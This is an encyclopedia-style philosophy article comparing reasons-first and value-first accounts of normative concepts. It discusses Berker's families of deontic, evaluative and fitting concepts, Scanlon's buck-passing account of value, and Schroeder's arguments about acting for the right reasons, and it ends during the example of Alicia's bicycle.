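# Reasons-first and value-first accounts of normative concepts

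## Normative concepts and what it means for one to come first

Normative concepts are the concepts people use to say what someone should do, what is worth having and which responses a thing deserves. *Ought*, *good*, *admirable* and *reason* are examples, and facts that involve them are normative facts. Many philosophers suspect that one of these concepts explains the rest, but they disagree about which. On the reasons-first view, a thing is good because its features give people reasons to want it, protect it or admire it. On the value-first view, a fact is a reason to act because the act bears on something good. Two people can disagree about which view is right even if they agree about which things are good and about what to do in nearly every situation.

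Suppose you have promised to meet a friend for dinner, and on the way you pass a child drowning in a pond. If you wade in to save the child, you will miss the dinner. Almost everyone would agree that you ought to save the child. The child's survival would be good. It would be fitting to admire you afterwards. And the child's danger is a reason to wade in, a much stronger one than the reason your promise gives you to keep walking. These claims use, in order, four families of concepts: deontic (from the Greek for duty), evaluative, fittingness, and reasons.

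### Duty and value

The deontic family includes *ought*, *required*, *permitted* and *forbidden*. The evaluative family includes *good*, *bad*, *neutral*, *better* and *worse*. *The Deontic, the Evaluative, and the Fitting* (Berker 2022) lists five differences between the two families, which suggest that they are not just two vocabularies for one subject.

*Required* and *permitted* are what logicians call duals. Saving the child is required exactly when not saving the child is not permitted, so either concept can be used to define the other. Berker thinks it would be arbitrary to call one of them more basic, just as it would be arbitrary to choose between *possible* and *necessary*. *Good* has no dual. If it would be good to have dinner with your friend, staying at home could still be good, bad or neither.

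*Bad* is the polar opposite of *good*, so a thing can fail to be good without being bad. *Forbidden* is not the polar opposite of *permitted* in this sense, because it means only *not permitted*.

Goodness also comes in degrees. One outcome can be better than another, or very good, or the best, whereas no act is "more required" than another or "somewhat forbidden". Berker's example of people overlooking this is a much-cited psychology study in which Fiery Cushman, Liane Young and Marc Hauser asked people to rate actions from 1 ("Forbidden") through 4 ("Permissible") to 7 ("Obligatory"), though it is hard to see what a 3 could mean on that scale.

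Deontic concepts have no equivalent of the neutral state between good and bad. If a rope and a pole would rescue a child equally well, using the rope is permitted but not required, yet nobody would say it is halfway between required and forbidden.

The last difference is that what you are required to do depends on what else you could do, whereas the goodness of a thing does not. Suppose five more children are drowning in a second pond, and you can reach only one pond in time. Saving the first child would be just as good as before, yet many people would say that you must now save the five. This is the least secure difference on the list. Absolutists think that intentionally killing an innocent person is forbidden whatever else you could do, so they will deny that deontic status always depends on the alternatives. Berker finds absolutism wildly implausible, but he also offers a weaker claim,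 that deontic status typically depends on the alternatives and goodness does not.

So being required is not simply a way of being good, though it may still *depend* on what is good. Maximizing consequentialists hold that an act is required if it leads to the best outcome, and Berker reads them as saying that it is required *because* it does. Since nothing depends on itself, that reading presupposes that being required and being good belong to different families.

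### Fittingness and reasons

When bystanders admire you for the rescue, their admiration is fitting, in that you merit it. Berker argues that *fitting*, *merited*, *warranted*, *apt* and related concepts make up a third family. Many everyday adjectives build on this family, as Richard Brandt pointed out in 1946. An admirable person is someone it is fitting to admire, and a trustworthy person is someone it is fitting to trust.

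Most philosophers classify fittingness as deontic, usually without deciding whether it is a sort of permission or a sort of requirement. Berker argues that it is neither. If you had walked past the pond, shame would have been fitting, and "you are permitted to feel ashamed" is far too weak to express that. Requirement is too strong, because a shelter may house thirty lovable cats and nobody is required to love each of them. Even if the shelter had only one lovable cat, you wouldn't be required to love it. A defender of the deontic reading could say that *fitting* means "permitted" inside some adjectives and "required" inside others. But nothing in the way that endings like "-able" and "-worthy" work supports such a split, so the defender has to claim that ordinary language badly misdescribes the normative facts.

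Fittingness also differs from goodness in having no neutral state, since *unfitting* means only "not fitting". If someone admires you for tying your right shoe before your left, the admiration is plainly unfitting.

Reasons are harder to place, because the vocabulary is scattered over the other families. To have decisive reason to do something is much the same as being required to do it, and to have sufficient reason is much the same as being permitted. A reasonable response is a fitting one. What remains is the relation that a single fact has to an act or attitude when it counts in favour of it, as the child's danger counts in favour of wading in. This is what *reason* means in the dispute about priority. On Berker's account it has the same profile as goodness:

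| | Required, permitted, forbidden | Good, neutral, bad | Fitting, unfitting | Reason for, reason against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has a dual | Yes | No | No | No |
| Has a polar opposite | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Comes in grades | No | Yes | Probably | Yes |
| Has a neutral state | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Depends on alternatives | Yes | No | No | No |

Unlike Berker, Olson follows Jonathan Dancy in classing *reason* as a deontic concept, along with *ought* and *duty*, in *Buck-Passing and the Consequentialism/Deontology Distinction*. This choice affects how the dispute between reasons-first and value-first accounts relates to an older question, which most philosophers now know from John Rawls, about whether the right is prior to the good or the good prior to the right. On Olson's list, anyone who explains value in terms of reasons thereby puts the right before the good, but this does not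 follow on Berker's list.

The matching columns for value and reasons are consistent with both value-first and reasons-first accounts. Reasons may have weights because some things are better than others, or some things may be better than others because the reasons in their favour weigh more.

### Which reasons and which goods

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) distinguishes normative reasons, which favour an action, from motivating reasons, for which somebody acts. Suppose a child is in danger in a pond and you wade in to help only because a camera is running. The child's danger is still the normative reason to wade in, but your motivating reason is the camera. People also use "reason" for any explanation, as when wet grass is the reason the child slipped. Reasons of this kind don't favour any action, and the reasons-first view concerns only normative reasons.

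Normative reasons can be objective or subjective. Schroeder (2020), in *The fundamental reason for reasons fundamentalism*, uses the example of Bernie, whose glass contains petrol that he reasonably believes is gin. The petrol is an objective reason not to take a sip, because it makes sipping a bad idea whatever Bernie believes. Because he reasonably believes it is gin, he also has a subjective reason to take a sip, which is a sensible thing to do from his point of view. Most philosophers who start from reasons treat objective reasons as basic and explain subjective reasons in terms of them. Some do the reverse, and Schroeder leaves the matter open.

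A reason also falls short of a verdict about what you ought to do. Your promise still counts in favour of walking on, even though you ought not to, and that is partly why you owe your friend a phone call. Berker thinks it is confused to call the promise a small or provisional requirement, because a reason favours the act, not the act's being required. When you have only one reason, it doesn't always amount to a requirement. If your only evidence about whether it will rain is one very weak piece of evidence that it will, you have a reason to believe that it will rain, but you are not required to believe it.

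We also need to distinguish senses of *good*. The child's life has final value, or value for its own sake, while the rope has instrumental value, because of what you can do with it. Rabinowicz, in *Value*, puts the same contrast in terms of fittingness, saying that it is fitting to favour some things for their own sake and others for the sake of their effects. What is good also differs from what is good *for* someone. If a burglar finds your house empty while you are at the pond, that is good for the burglar, but few people would call it good. The dispute about priority is mainly about what is good without the "for", and about final value in particular, since a thing's instrumental value depends on the value of something it leads to.

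### What "first" means

The claim that value comes before duty might mean that the *concept* of duty contains the concept of value, so that anyone who fully understood the word "duty" would see that it means something like "the act that does the most good". G. E. Moore held this view in 1903, but few have followed him. The problem is that someone who denies that you must always do the most good seems to have a different moral opinion, not a poor grasp of the word.

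She might mean instead that value is part of what duty *is*. Chemists found out what water is by investigating it, and could not have learned this from the meaning of the word "water". Similarly, a philosopher can hope to find out what it is for an act to be a duty without supposing that the meaning of the word "duty" contains the answer. Such an account of the nature of a property is a real analysis.

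Or she might mean that each duty holds *because of* some fact about value. On this reading, you ought to wade in because of the good it would do. This non-causal "because" is called grounding, and Berker (2018), in *The Unity of Grounding*, argues that the question about the right and the good was about grounding all along.

He argues by elimination, and the most instructive step rules out necessary connection. Suppose that, necessarily, an act is right if and only if it does at least as much good as any alternative. Then no act could change in one of these respects without changing in the other. This connection is symmetric, but the consequentialist wants an asymmetric one, on which the act is right because it does the most good and not the other way around.

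A. C. Ewing, writing in 1947, accepted the same formula, that we ought always to do the best we can, but reversed the order of explanation. As Olson explains, Ewing thought that to call an outcome the best is already to say that we ought to choose it. On this view, the formula is true because of what "best" means, and *ought* comes first.

Identity doesn't give an order of explanation either. If being good simply is having features that give reasons, then "it is good" and "it has features that give reasons" state the same fact, and a fact cannot hold because of itself. So a real analysis gives an order of explanation only with a further assumption. Schroeder, who has defended the reasons-first view as a real analysis, suggests the assumption that facts about what grounds what hold because of the natures of the properties involved. He still thinks it is better to state the view in terms of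 grounding, because people who reject this assumption can accept that version too.

In terms of grounding, the reasons-first view makes two claims:

- Every other normative fact holds, at least in part, because of facts about reasons.
- No basic fact about reasons holds because of any other kind of normative fact.

The value-first view has the same form:

- Every other normative fact holds, at least in part, because of facts about value.
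- No basic fact about value holds because of any other kind of normative fact.

A kind of fact can be basic even if some facts of that kind depend on others. For example, you have a reason to run towards the pond because you have a reason to save the child, and neither side needs to deny that.

The two views explain the pond case in different orders. The reasons-first philosopher starts with the fact that the child's danger counts in favour of rescue and your promise counts, less strongly, in favour of dinner. On this view, you ought to save the child because the reason for rescue is stronger, and the child's survival is good because there is reason to want it and to bring it about. The value-first philosopher starts with the good of the child's survival. The danger is then a reason to wade in because wading in would secure that good, and you ought to wade in because of how the goods at stake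 compare or, on another version, because of how each of them calls for a response.

That last alternative matters because the value-first view is easily mistaken for consequentialism. Berker notes that consequentialists make the further claim that all good is there to be promoted. One can hold that the value of your friendship explains why you should keep your promises to your friend without thinking that you should break one whenever that would lead to more promises being kept overall.

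A philosopher can also accept part of either view. Many agree that what you ought to do depends on your reasons, but think that those reasons depend on value, fittingness, or virtue. They accept the local claim that reasons are prior to *ought*, but reject the global reasons-first view. Wodak (2020) doubts that any normative concept comes first, and complains in *Who's on First?* that philosophers often attribute a global view to historical figures because they held a local one.

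Both views concern order *within* the normative, and neither settles whether normative facts rest on anything outside it. Naturalists think they do, and that the underlying facts are of the ordinary kind studied through observation and science. Non-naturalists think at least some normative facts have no such basis. Among reasons-first philosophers, Derek Parfit and T. M. Scanlon hold that the basic facts about reasons rest on nothing. Schroeder has argued that they rest on facts about desire and about what would promote what a person desires. Berker counts both positions as reasons-first by distinguishing "first, full stop" from "normatively first". Schroeder's view requires only that reasons be normatively first, which is the weaker claim.

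The value-first side can divide in the same way. A hedonist may say that being good is just being pleasant, and that all reasons and duties depend on goodness. Moore, who thought goodness was a simple property that nothing could explain, could agree that reasons and duties depend on it but reject the claim that being good is just being pleasant.

### From Brentano to Scanlon

The idea that a thing's value depends on the responses it calls for is older than the present vocabulary of reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitting Attitude Theories of Value* traces it to Henry Sidgwick in 1874 and to the Austrian philosopher Franz Brentano in 1889. Brentano held that a thing is good if it is correct to love it, in a very wide sense of "love". Moore admired Brentano's work but took the opposite approach in *Principia Ethica* (1903), where goodness is indefinable and duty is defined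 as producing the most of it. By 1912 he had given up that definition of duty. W. D. Ross then argued, in *The Right and the Good* (1930), that the good an act would do is only one of several considerations that bear on whether it is right. Having made a promise is another, and these considerations can conflict. In 1947 Ewing defined goodness itself in terms of "ought", holding that a thing is good if one ought to have a favourable attitude towards it, such as desire or admiration. In 1959 he restated this in terms of reasons, saying that a thing is good in itself if its nature provides a reason to favour it.

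Ewing's later formula is very close to the one in Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), the book that did most to revive the approach. On Scanlon's formula, to be valuable is to have other properties that give reasons. Philosophers dispute how far Scanlon was continuing the older tradition. Heuer (2010) points out in *Beyond Wrong Reasons* that one can state Scanlon's account in terms of reasons to act, without mentioning attitudes, which is hardly possible with Brentano's. In *Reason fundamentalism and what is wrong with it*, Broome attacks the primacy of reasons, which he calls a dogma of the last half-century. He illustrates it with a remark by the legal and moral philosopher Joseph Raz that whatever is normative is so through its relation to reasons. But Raz also explained reasons for action by value. Wodak sees no inconsistency in this, since a relation to reasons could mark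 a fact as normative even if something else explains the reasons, and he concludes that it is a mistake to count Raz among the reasons-first philosophers.

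## The reasons-first account of value

A reasons-first philosopher has to explain what it is for something to be good, and most recent discussion starts from Scanlon's explanation in *What We Owe to Each Other*. Scanlon wrote that to call a thing valuable is to say that some of its other properties give us reasons to treat it in certain ways. He called this a buck-passing account because it passes the job of providing reasons from goodness to those other properties.

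Stratton-Lake (2017), in *The Buck Passing Account of Value*, finds two claims here:

- The positive thesis: for a thing to be good is for it to have properties that give us reason to have a pro-attitude towards it and to act in certain positive ways towards it.
- The negative thesis: the fact that a thing is good is never itself a reason to have that attitude or to act in those ways.

The positive thesis is the one that puts reasons before value. Scanlon seems to have assumed that the negative thesis follows from it.

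Both theses need refining. Stratton-Lake would limit the positive thesis to reasons for attitudes, leaving out actions. He also requires that everyone has these reasons and that they come from the thing itself, so a bribe to admire it shouldn't count. In *The Normative and the Evaluative*, Rowland (2018) uses "pro-attitude" broadly enough to cover promoting and protecting, and explains final value by reasons to respond to a thing for its own sake.

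The account leaves open which things are good. A hedonist can accept it, and so can someone who thinks equality matters even when it makes nobody happier. On this account, the two disagree about whether there is reason to want equality for its own sake.

### The pleasant resort

Scanlon's best-known example is a pleasant holiday resort. On the view he attributes to Moore, the resort's pleasantness makes it good, and its goodness gives you a reason to go there.

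On Scanlon's account, the resort's pleasantness is itself a reason to visit it and to recommend it to a friend, without goodness as a middle step. For the resort to be good is just for it to have some property, in this case pleasantness, that gives people reasons like these, so its goodness isn't a further product of the pleasantness. Goodness is therefore a higher-order property, the property of having other properties that give people such reasons.

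On the reasons-first account, being valuable is a little like having an alibi. If you were at the cinema during the burglary, being there kept you away from the house and gave you an alibi, but the alibi didn't also keep you away.

Scanlon's other example is a discovery that casts light on the causes of cancer. The fact that it does so is a reason to applaud it and to support similar research. These responses differ from visiting a resort or recommending it for a holiday, but the discovery is good in the same sense as the resort, because it too has a property that gives us reasons to respond favourably.

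### The case for passing the buck

Scanlon's first argument is that goodness would add nothing to the reasons we already have. The resort's pleasantness completely explains why you have reason to go, and being told that the resort is also good gives you no further reason. Suikkanen (2004), in *Reasons and Value*, makes the same point with a toothache. You go to the dentist because your tooth hurts, and the value of healthy teeth, or of being free from pain, seems to add nothing to that reason.

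This redundancy argument works against anyone who treats goodness as an additional reason. But a value-first philosopher can agree that there is only one reason to see the dentist, and claim that the pain is a reason *because* pain is bad. Badness then helps explain why the pain is a reason, without being a second reason itself. Suikkanen replies that anyone who says this must show why the explanation is needed. That demand seems fair, but it doesn't refute the value-first view.

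The argument may also count against Scanlon's own view of wrongness. He thinks an act's wrongness is a sufficient reason not to do it, but one could object that the wrongness of a cruel act adds no reason beyond its cruelty. McNaughton and Rawling (2003) discuss Stratton-Lake's proposal that Scanlon avoid this objection by passing the buck for wrongness as well, and they argue that the proposal fails.

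Even if goodness gives no reasons, the positive thesis doesn't follow. Jonathan Dancy has suggested that the resort's pleasantness might both make the resort good and give you a reason to go, with neither result explaining the other. Suikkanen objects that we then couldn't explain why value and reasons always go together. We know without investigating each valuable novel that it gives someone a reason to do something. This would be strange if being valuable and giving reasons were distinct properties, even if both depended on the novel's other features. On the buck-passing account there is no coincidence to explain, since to be valuable is to have reason-giving properties. (This leaves aside goods that nobody is in a position to respond to.) Rowland makes the same objection and adds that views like Dancy's posit more basic properties than they need. But a value-first account can also explain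 the correlation, by explaining reasons in terms of value. So the objection counts against Dancy's view but doesn't help us choose between reasons-first and value-first accounts.

Scanlon also argued from the variety of good things. Scanlon (2023) says in *Understanding Good of a Kind and Good for in Terms of Reasons* that this led him to the reasons-first account. He wanted an alternative to the idea that goodness is a property that comes in amounts, and that we have reason to promote whatever has more of it. We call resorts, discoveries, friendships and string quartets good, and he found it implausible that a single property is our reason for favouring all of them. He also found it hard to see how anything so abstract could be a reason, whereas it is fairly obvious why pleasantness matters.

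The responses we have reason to give valuable things vary as much as the things themselves. In his book, Scanlon imagines an office building that plays Beethoven's late quartets in its lifts and toilets. Whoever arranged this has ensured that people hear a lot of Beethoven, but has misunderstood what kind of attention the music deserves. Suikkanen considers someone who treats friendship as something to produce in quantity. Such a person would betray an old friend to gain several new ones, and so would be unlikely to keep any friends for long. On the buck-passing account, the reasons your friends give you are mostly reasons to stand by them, and you need not have any reason to make as many friends as possible.

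This argument, too, refutes only some value-first views. Moore's simple property of goodness seems unlikely to be the one source of all our reasons. But Raz, who explained reasons by value, also thought that there are many values and denied that we must always promote the most value, as Scanlon acknowledges. Suikkanen argues that even this kind of view gets friendship wrong, because it derives your reason to help a friend from the abstract value of friendship, which makes the friend replaceable. A value-first philosopher could answer that the reason comes from the value of this particular friend or friendship.

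Scanlon's last argument starts from an observation of Moore's. However fully you describe something in natural terms, it still seems sensible to ask whether it is good. Moore concluded that goodness must be a further, non-natural property. Scanlon thinks the question stays open for a simpler reason. To ask whether something is good is to ask whether its features give us reasons, and we can't settle that just by listing the features. We have to draw a practical conclusion from them.

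Against Scanlon, one can also ask, "This has properties that give us reason to care about it, but is it good?", and this question can feel open too. Suikkanen replies that judgements about reasons are local, whereas judgements about value are general. He can wonder whether to carry on writing or join a friend for coffee without comparing the overall value of his career with that of the friendship. This explains why one or two judgements about reasons don't settle a question about value. But the account says that a thing's value consists in all the reasons it gives in all circumstances, and Suikkanen's reply doesn't explain why the question should still feel open to somebody who has considered them all.

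A buck-passer can do better by treating the positive thesis as a real analysis, which, like the chemists' account of water, can be true even while the question feels open. But a hedonist who identifies goodness with pleasantness can say the same. And anyone who thinks goodness is normative, whichever normative concept they put first, can explain why a purely natural description leaves the question open. So the open question gives the buck-passing account only modest support.

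### Reasons that are already evaluative

In his resort example, Scanlon described pleasantness as a natural property. Jay Wallace objected that calling a resort pleasant isn't a neutral description, since it draws attention to what is good about the experience of staying there. Scanlon agreed in a 2002 reply. He had meant only that goodness itself gives no reasons, and he accepted that more specific evaluative properties often do.

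The account can therefore take several forms, and Heuer (2006), in *Explaining Reasons*, distinguishes three:

- Only natural, non-normative properties give the reasons.
- Natural properties give some of the reasons and evaluative properties give others.
- Only evaluative properties give the reasons, though goodness itself is not one of them.

On the purely natural version, we could explain what it is to be valuable without mentioning any evaluative property. After his reply to Wallace, Scanlon held the mixed version, which raises a problem for anyone who wants reasons to come first. If the resort's pleasantness is evaluative and gives you a reason to go, then that reason seems to rest on a value.

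Scanlon answers that we can understand the more specific evaluative properties in terms of reasons too. Courage is largely a settled tendency to respond correctly to the reasons for and against taking a risk. Someone who wades into a dangerous river to save a child is usually thinking about the child and the current, not about the value of courage. But the rest of us have reason to admire her courage and to raise our own children to be brave. Loyalty is different, because someone who keeps a friend's secret at some risk to herself does act out of loyalty. Even then, she is responding to the fact that he is her friend, which is the sort of consideration loyalty is concerned with.

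Pleasantness is a less clear case. Scanlon says that a person has reason to seek a pleasant experience because of what it is like. Heuer, who defends a value-first view, similarly says that giving reasons is only one aspect of being pleasant or cruel, and that the other aspects, such as what a pleasant experience feels like, explain why there are reasons. They agree that the character of the experience explains the reason, but disagree about whether that character is part of the experience's value. It is hard to think of a case that would settle the matter.

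Heuer also argues that natural properties can't give reasons by themselves, which would rule out the purely natural version and leave only evaluative properties to give reasons in the mixed version. She takes an example from Parfit, in which a building is on fire and you can save your life only by jumping into a canal. This looks like a natural fact that is a reason to jump. Now suppose that the person in the building is Claudia, whose long relationship has just ended and who lost her job on the same day. Heuer thinks that we can't yet tell whether the fact gives Claudia a reason to jump. If we learn that the relationship was abusive, and that it had left her too worn out to look for anything better than a boring, badly paid job, it becomes clear that she has one. But to call the relationship abusive or the job unrewarding is to evaluate them. Heuer thinks that more natural facts wouldn't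 settle the question, since we could always imagine further circumstances in which the same facts gave no reason. Cruelty is different, because if some rough treatment turns out to have been medically necessary, we conclude that it wasn't cruel, rather than that it was cruel but there was no reason against it.

As Heuer says, this evidence is inductive, and I doubt that anyone inclined to pass the buck has to accept it.

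Most philosophers think two situations can't differ in value unless they also differ in some natural respect. If so, a full enough description of how Claudia's partner treated her would settle whether the relationship was abusive, and with it whether she has a reason to jump. A reasons-first philosopher can also welcome Heuer's own explanation of Parfit's example, since it explains one reason by another. She says that nearly everyone in the burning building has a reason to jump because nearly everyone has some reason to go on living.

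Heuer's objection to the purely evaluative version is better. Suppose you have a reason to see Tom Stoppard's play *Jumpers* because it would be entertaining. More specifically, the play is funny, and more specifically still, its language is witty and it is sharp about a philosopher's vanities. Scanlon argued that the resort's goodness isn't a reason, since it is neither an additional reason, on top of the pleasantness, nor the only one. But being entertaining is neither an additional reason, on top of the wit, nor the only one, so by the same test it wouldn't be a reason to see the play. Only the most specific description of the play's merits would be, if there is one. Heuer concludes that the test is bad. Being entertaining is a way of being good, just as being cruel is a way of being bad, and goodness is a reason too, though a very unspecific one.

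Scanlon replies that the order of explanation changes as we move up the list. The wit is a reason to see the play only because it helps to make the evening entertaining, but the prospect of an entertaining evening isn't a reason only because it makes the play good. Heuer herself notes that "entertaining" identifies the sort of reason you have, whereas "good" indicates only that you have some reason, which is more or less what we would expect from the positive thesis. So the *Jumpers* example counts against the claim that goodness is never a reason, but much less against the claim that reasons explain goodness.

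### Whether goodness can be a reason as well

People often say that you should read a book because it is so good. Parfit accepted the positive thesis but didn't want to call such people mistaken. If a medicine is the safest, the most effective and the best, he thought it would be odd to count three reasons to take it. Its being the best could still be a *derivative* reason, whose force comes entirely from the facts that make it the best.

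Stratton-Lake doubts that there can be reasons of this kind. The fact that the medicine is good is different from the fact that it will bring down your fever, so if each is a reason, there are two reasons. If the goodness has no weight, it favours taking the medicine to no degree, which sounds like not favouring it at all. If it has some weight, we need to know why you don't have more reason to take the medicine than its effect on your fever alone gives you.

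The second half of this dilemma relies on a principle that Schroeder (2006), in *Buck-Passers' Negative Thesis*, calls Additivity: if two facts are each reasons for you to do something, together they are a better reason than either alone. Schroeder rejects it. Ronnie likes dancing, and there will be dancing at tonight's party. We can truly cite either fact as a reason for him to go, but the two together count no more than either alone. Someone who keeps Additivity has to say that only the combination is really a reason, and that nearly everything people ordinarily say about their reasons is false.

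Stratton-Lake replies that an incomplete description can still be true. If you say that the red car is yours, that is true even though you left out the make and model. Alternatively, Ronnie's love of dancing may explain why the dancing is a reason for him, without being a reason itself. Either reply seems good enough to defend Additivity against the Ronnie example.

Schroeder's other example is harder. A friend assures Nate that there is a reason for him to go into the living room, but won't say what it is, because a surprise party is waiting there. Nate trusts his friend and goes in. It would be odd to say that he acted for no reason, yet all he knew was that there was a reason. Schroeder suggests that when you act for a reason, you must believe something that would be a reason if it were true. If that is right, the fact that there is a reason for Nate to go in is itself a reason for him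 to go in.

This matters because nobody could deny the positive thesis about the fact that there is a reason. That fact can't make itself true, so some other reason, such as the party, must do so. If the fact that there is a reason can still be a reason, then so can a thing's goodness, even if the buck-passer is right about what goodness is.

Stratton-Lake concedes that a medicine's goodness can be a reason for you to take it as long as you don't know what makes it good, and this would apply to Nate. Once you learn that the medicine brings down fevers, its goodness stops being a reason for you. He compares this to seeing muddy tyre tracks that lead to a garage. The tracks are evidence that the car is inside, and so that somebody is at home. If you have already seen the car through the window, the tracks should not make you any more confident that somebody is at home.

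But the comparison supports more than he concludes from it. Suppose that the tracks alone would make you 80 per cent confident that someone is at home, and that seeing the car makes you 90 per cent confident, with or without the tracks. The tracks are still evidence with a strength of their own, but that strength doesn't add to the strength of what you saw. The dilemma about weight seemed to exclude this possibility. Stratton-Lake could answer that reasons for action work differently from evidence, but then the tracks would be a poor model for the medicine.

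Scanlon now accepts that goodness can be a reason, even for someone who knows what makes the thing good. A carpenter should choose a hammer because it has the right weight and balance and a handle that won't give her blisters. The fact that it is a good hammer isn't a further reason for her. But if you are buying her a present, the fact that the hammer has the properties she has reason to want is the right sort of reason for you to choose it. Similarly, if a holiday would be good for you, that just means that you have reason to want it because of how it would affect your life, so you would be double counting if you treated this as an extra reason to go. But for a friend who is wondering whether to pay for the holiday, the fact that it would be good for you can be a reason. These examples show that we can analyse a kind of goodness in terms of reasons and still allow it to be a reason for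 somebody. They don't show that final value ever gives a reason, because they concern only being good as a hammer and being good for someone.

So the positive thesis doesn't need the negative one. If the medicine's goodness is a reason only because its effect on your fever is one, the explanation still starts from a reason and not from goodness. The buck-passer needs to deny only that goodness is ever a *non-derivative* reason, one whose force doesn't come from other reasons. Rowland states the redundancy argument in this weaker form. If you would have a relaxing and enjoyable week in St Ives, any reason you get from the fact that it would be good to go comes from the week's being relaxing and enjoyable. This claim is very plausible, but a value-first philosopher can accept it too, as long as being enjoyable is already a way of being good.

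## The reasons-first account of duty and of acting well

A reasons-first philosopher has to explain duty as well as goodness, and many people find the explanation of duty more convincing. Someone who doubts that a resort is good because of the reasons to visit it may still accept that you ought to do something because of the reasons to do it. Schroeder thinks this claim about *ought* is the core of the view's appeal and a model for explaining other normative facts. He has argued elsewhere for the whole view at once, from the premise that normative facts reduce to non-normative ones, but he grants that many philosophers reject that premise. In his 2020 paper he starts from *ought* instead and compares two arguments for putting reasons before it.

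### Exceptions to moral rules

The older argument, which Schroeder calls the classical argument, comes from Ross. He noticed that almost any rule about what people ought to do seems to have exceptions, and that they arise in the same way, when something else of moral importance is at stake. For example, "never lie" seems to have an exception when the truth would do great harm, and "always produce the most happiness" when a great injustice would leave people slightly happier overall.

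The exceptions also vary with what is at stake. In general, breaking a more important promise requires a better excuse. If you have promised to be on time for a meeting and someone falls over on the way, it is fine to help them up and arrive a few minutes late. If you have promised to come to a friend's wedding, helping someone up doesn't excuse you from the whole event. But if there has been a mass shooting and you are the only emergency doctor available, you may miss the wedding, and certainly the start of the meeting.

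Ross explains these verdicts by saying that different considerations compete. He called these considerations prima facie duties, and later philosophers have called them reasons. Ross compared them to physical forces. It is hard to find one equation for how everything moves, because a body's acceleration depends on the net force on it, and each force has its own laws. A separate absolute rule for each kind of promise, with its own list of exceptions, could give the same verdicts. But then it would be a coincidence that the lists match so closely, and that lying, unfair treatment and refusing to help all show the same pattern.

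Schroeder finds the same pattern outside duty. An excellent pianist may be admirable, but not if he is a jerk. If his talent is rare enough, he may be admirable despite being a jerk, but not if he is also a murderer.

However, goods can compete just as reasons can. A consequentialist who thinks that several things are good can say that it is good to keep promises and good to help the injured, and that you ought to do whatever secures the greater good. Like Ross's view, this predicts that breaking a more important promise requires a better excuse. Schroeder's best answer is that reasons favour actions, whereas outcomes are what is good or bad, so the two views should disagree about constraints, such as the duty not to kill one person to prevent two killings. But some consequentialists avoid the disagreement by ranking outcomes differently for each agent, and Schroeder admits that the argument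 then rests on fine distinctions between such rankings and reasons. The argument has even less force against a value-first philosopher like Raz, who isn't a consequentialist. He can accept everything Ross says about competing reasons, and add that each of them is a reason because of something valuable.

### Acting for the right reasons

Schroeder thinks that the classical argument is weak because it uses only half of what is distinctive about reasons. Reasons help to explain what we ought to do, but they are also what we consider when we deliberate, and we can act on them. His own argument, which he calls the fundamental argument, uses both roles. It goes roughly like this:

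1. Doing the right thing is different from acting well.
2. To act well is to do the right thing for the reasons that make it right.
3. More exactly, your ultimate motive has to match the most fundamental of those reasons.
4. If a reason were simply any fact that helps to explain what you ought to do, the most fundamental reasons would be the deepest facts in the true moral theory.
5. Only someone who knew that whole theory could then act well.
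6. But people who know no moral theory can act well.
7. So a reason isn't simply any fact that helps to explain what you ought to do. Instead, what you ought to do depends on which facts are reasons and on how strong they are.

Nearly everyone accepts that doing the right thing is different from acting well. Kant's example is a shopkeeper who charges fair prices only because it is good for business. He does the right thing, but only by accident, because fair prices happen to be profitable. Someone who acts well does the right thing non-accidentally, and whether she does so depends on her motives.

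Philosophers disagree about which motives matter for acting well. Sliwa (2016) argues in *Moral Worth and Moral Knowledge* that you act well if and only if you are moved by a concern to do what is right and by the knowledge that your act is right. Zoë Johnson King holds that you must do the right thing deliberately, out of a desire to do the right thing. Both accounts explain why the shopkeeper, who isn't trying to do the right thing, doesn't act well.

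A common objection is that there is something morally objectionable about wanting to do what is right "as such". A good person pulls a drowning child out of a pond for the child's sake, not for the sake of rightness. Schroeder isn't persuaded by this, and objects instead that moral action is one case of something much more general. You can believe what your evidence supports because of that evidence, or because you read it in your horoscope. You can fear a dangerous dog because it is snarling, or because it is brown. In each case you have the right response, but whether you respond well depends on why you respond that way.

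Sliwa's account looks strange when we extend it to these cases. Your fear of the dog would be appropriate only if you knew that it was appropriate, and feared the dog out of a desire to fear appropriate things. Knowledge would be impossible, since to know something you would first have to know that you knew it. Johnson King's account has a similar problem, because people don't usually fear dogs or form beliefs with the goal of doing so appropriately. Schroeder adds that if Sliwa's account were true of both moral and rational action, nobody could act morally and rationally at once, because the two would require incompatible motives. This doesn't seem to follow, since one person can want to do both what is right and what is rational.

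The right-reasons account, which Nomy Arpaly and Julia Markovits have defended for moral action, extends much more easily. If a dog's snarling makes it appropriate to fear the dog, and is also why you fear it, it is no accident that you fear something you should. The same is true of believing something on good evidence.

But the same account may not work for both fear and morality. We can decide to do something because it is right, whereas we rarely decide to be afraid, and nobody deserves praise for being frightened of a snarling dog. Sliwa also has a case that the right-reasons account handles badly. Suppose a nurse can't tell whether she ought to report a colleague's mistake, so she asks a wise friend and follows his advice to report it. She seems praiseworthy, but she is moved by the advice, which isn't what makes reporting the mistake right. In *Praise without Perfection*, Sliwa argues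 that, depending on how we define what makes an act right, the account must either deny that people like the nurse are praiseworthy or give unsavoury characters moral credit for wrong acts.

Sliwa's requirement of knowledge is also controversial. Sinhababu (2024), in *Moral Worth in Gettier Cases*, imagines two people who text a wise rabbi with moral questions. One gets a reply from the rabbi. The other gets a reply from a thief who has stolen the rabbi's phone and who happens to give the answer the rabbi would have given. Only the first person learns what is right, but Sinhababu thinks that they act equally well when they follow the advice. Huang (2025), in *Is Moral Knowledge Necessary for Moral Worth?*, replies that such cases don't show that knowledge is unnecessary. But if Sinhababu is right, some luck is compatible with acting well, and both sides need to say which kind isn't. Isserow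 (2019), in *Moral Worth and Doing the Right Thing by Accident*, argues that neither side can do so without making praise depend on how the agent would have acted in other circumstances, which it intuitively doesn't.

Perhaps there is more than one way to act well. A post on the Blog of the APA (2025) calls the opposition exaggerated and argues that people can deserve praise for their concerns as well as for their efforts to act on them. Schroeder's argument could survive this compromise, because it needs only one kind of acting well that consists in acting for the right reasons and doesn't require moral theory.

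### Alicia's bicycle

Alicia realises that she could knock Bob over if she gets off her bike carelessly, so she gets off carefully. The danger to Bob is a moral reason to be careful, and it is the reason for which she is careful. But suppose Alicia doesn't care whether Bob gets hurt, and is careful because she has a phobia about germs and wants to avoid touching him. Her motive matches a moral reason, but she deserves no moral credit.

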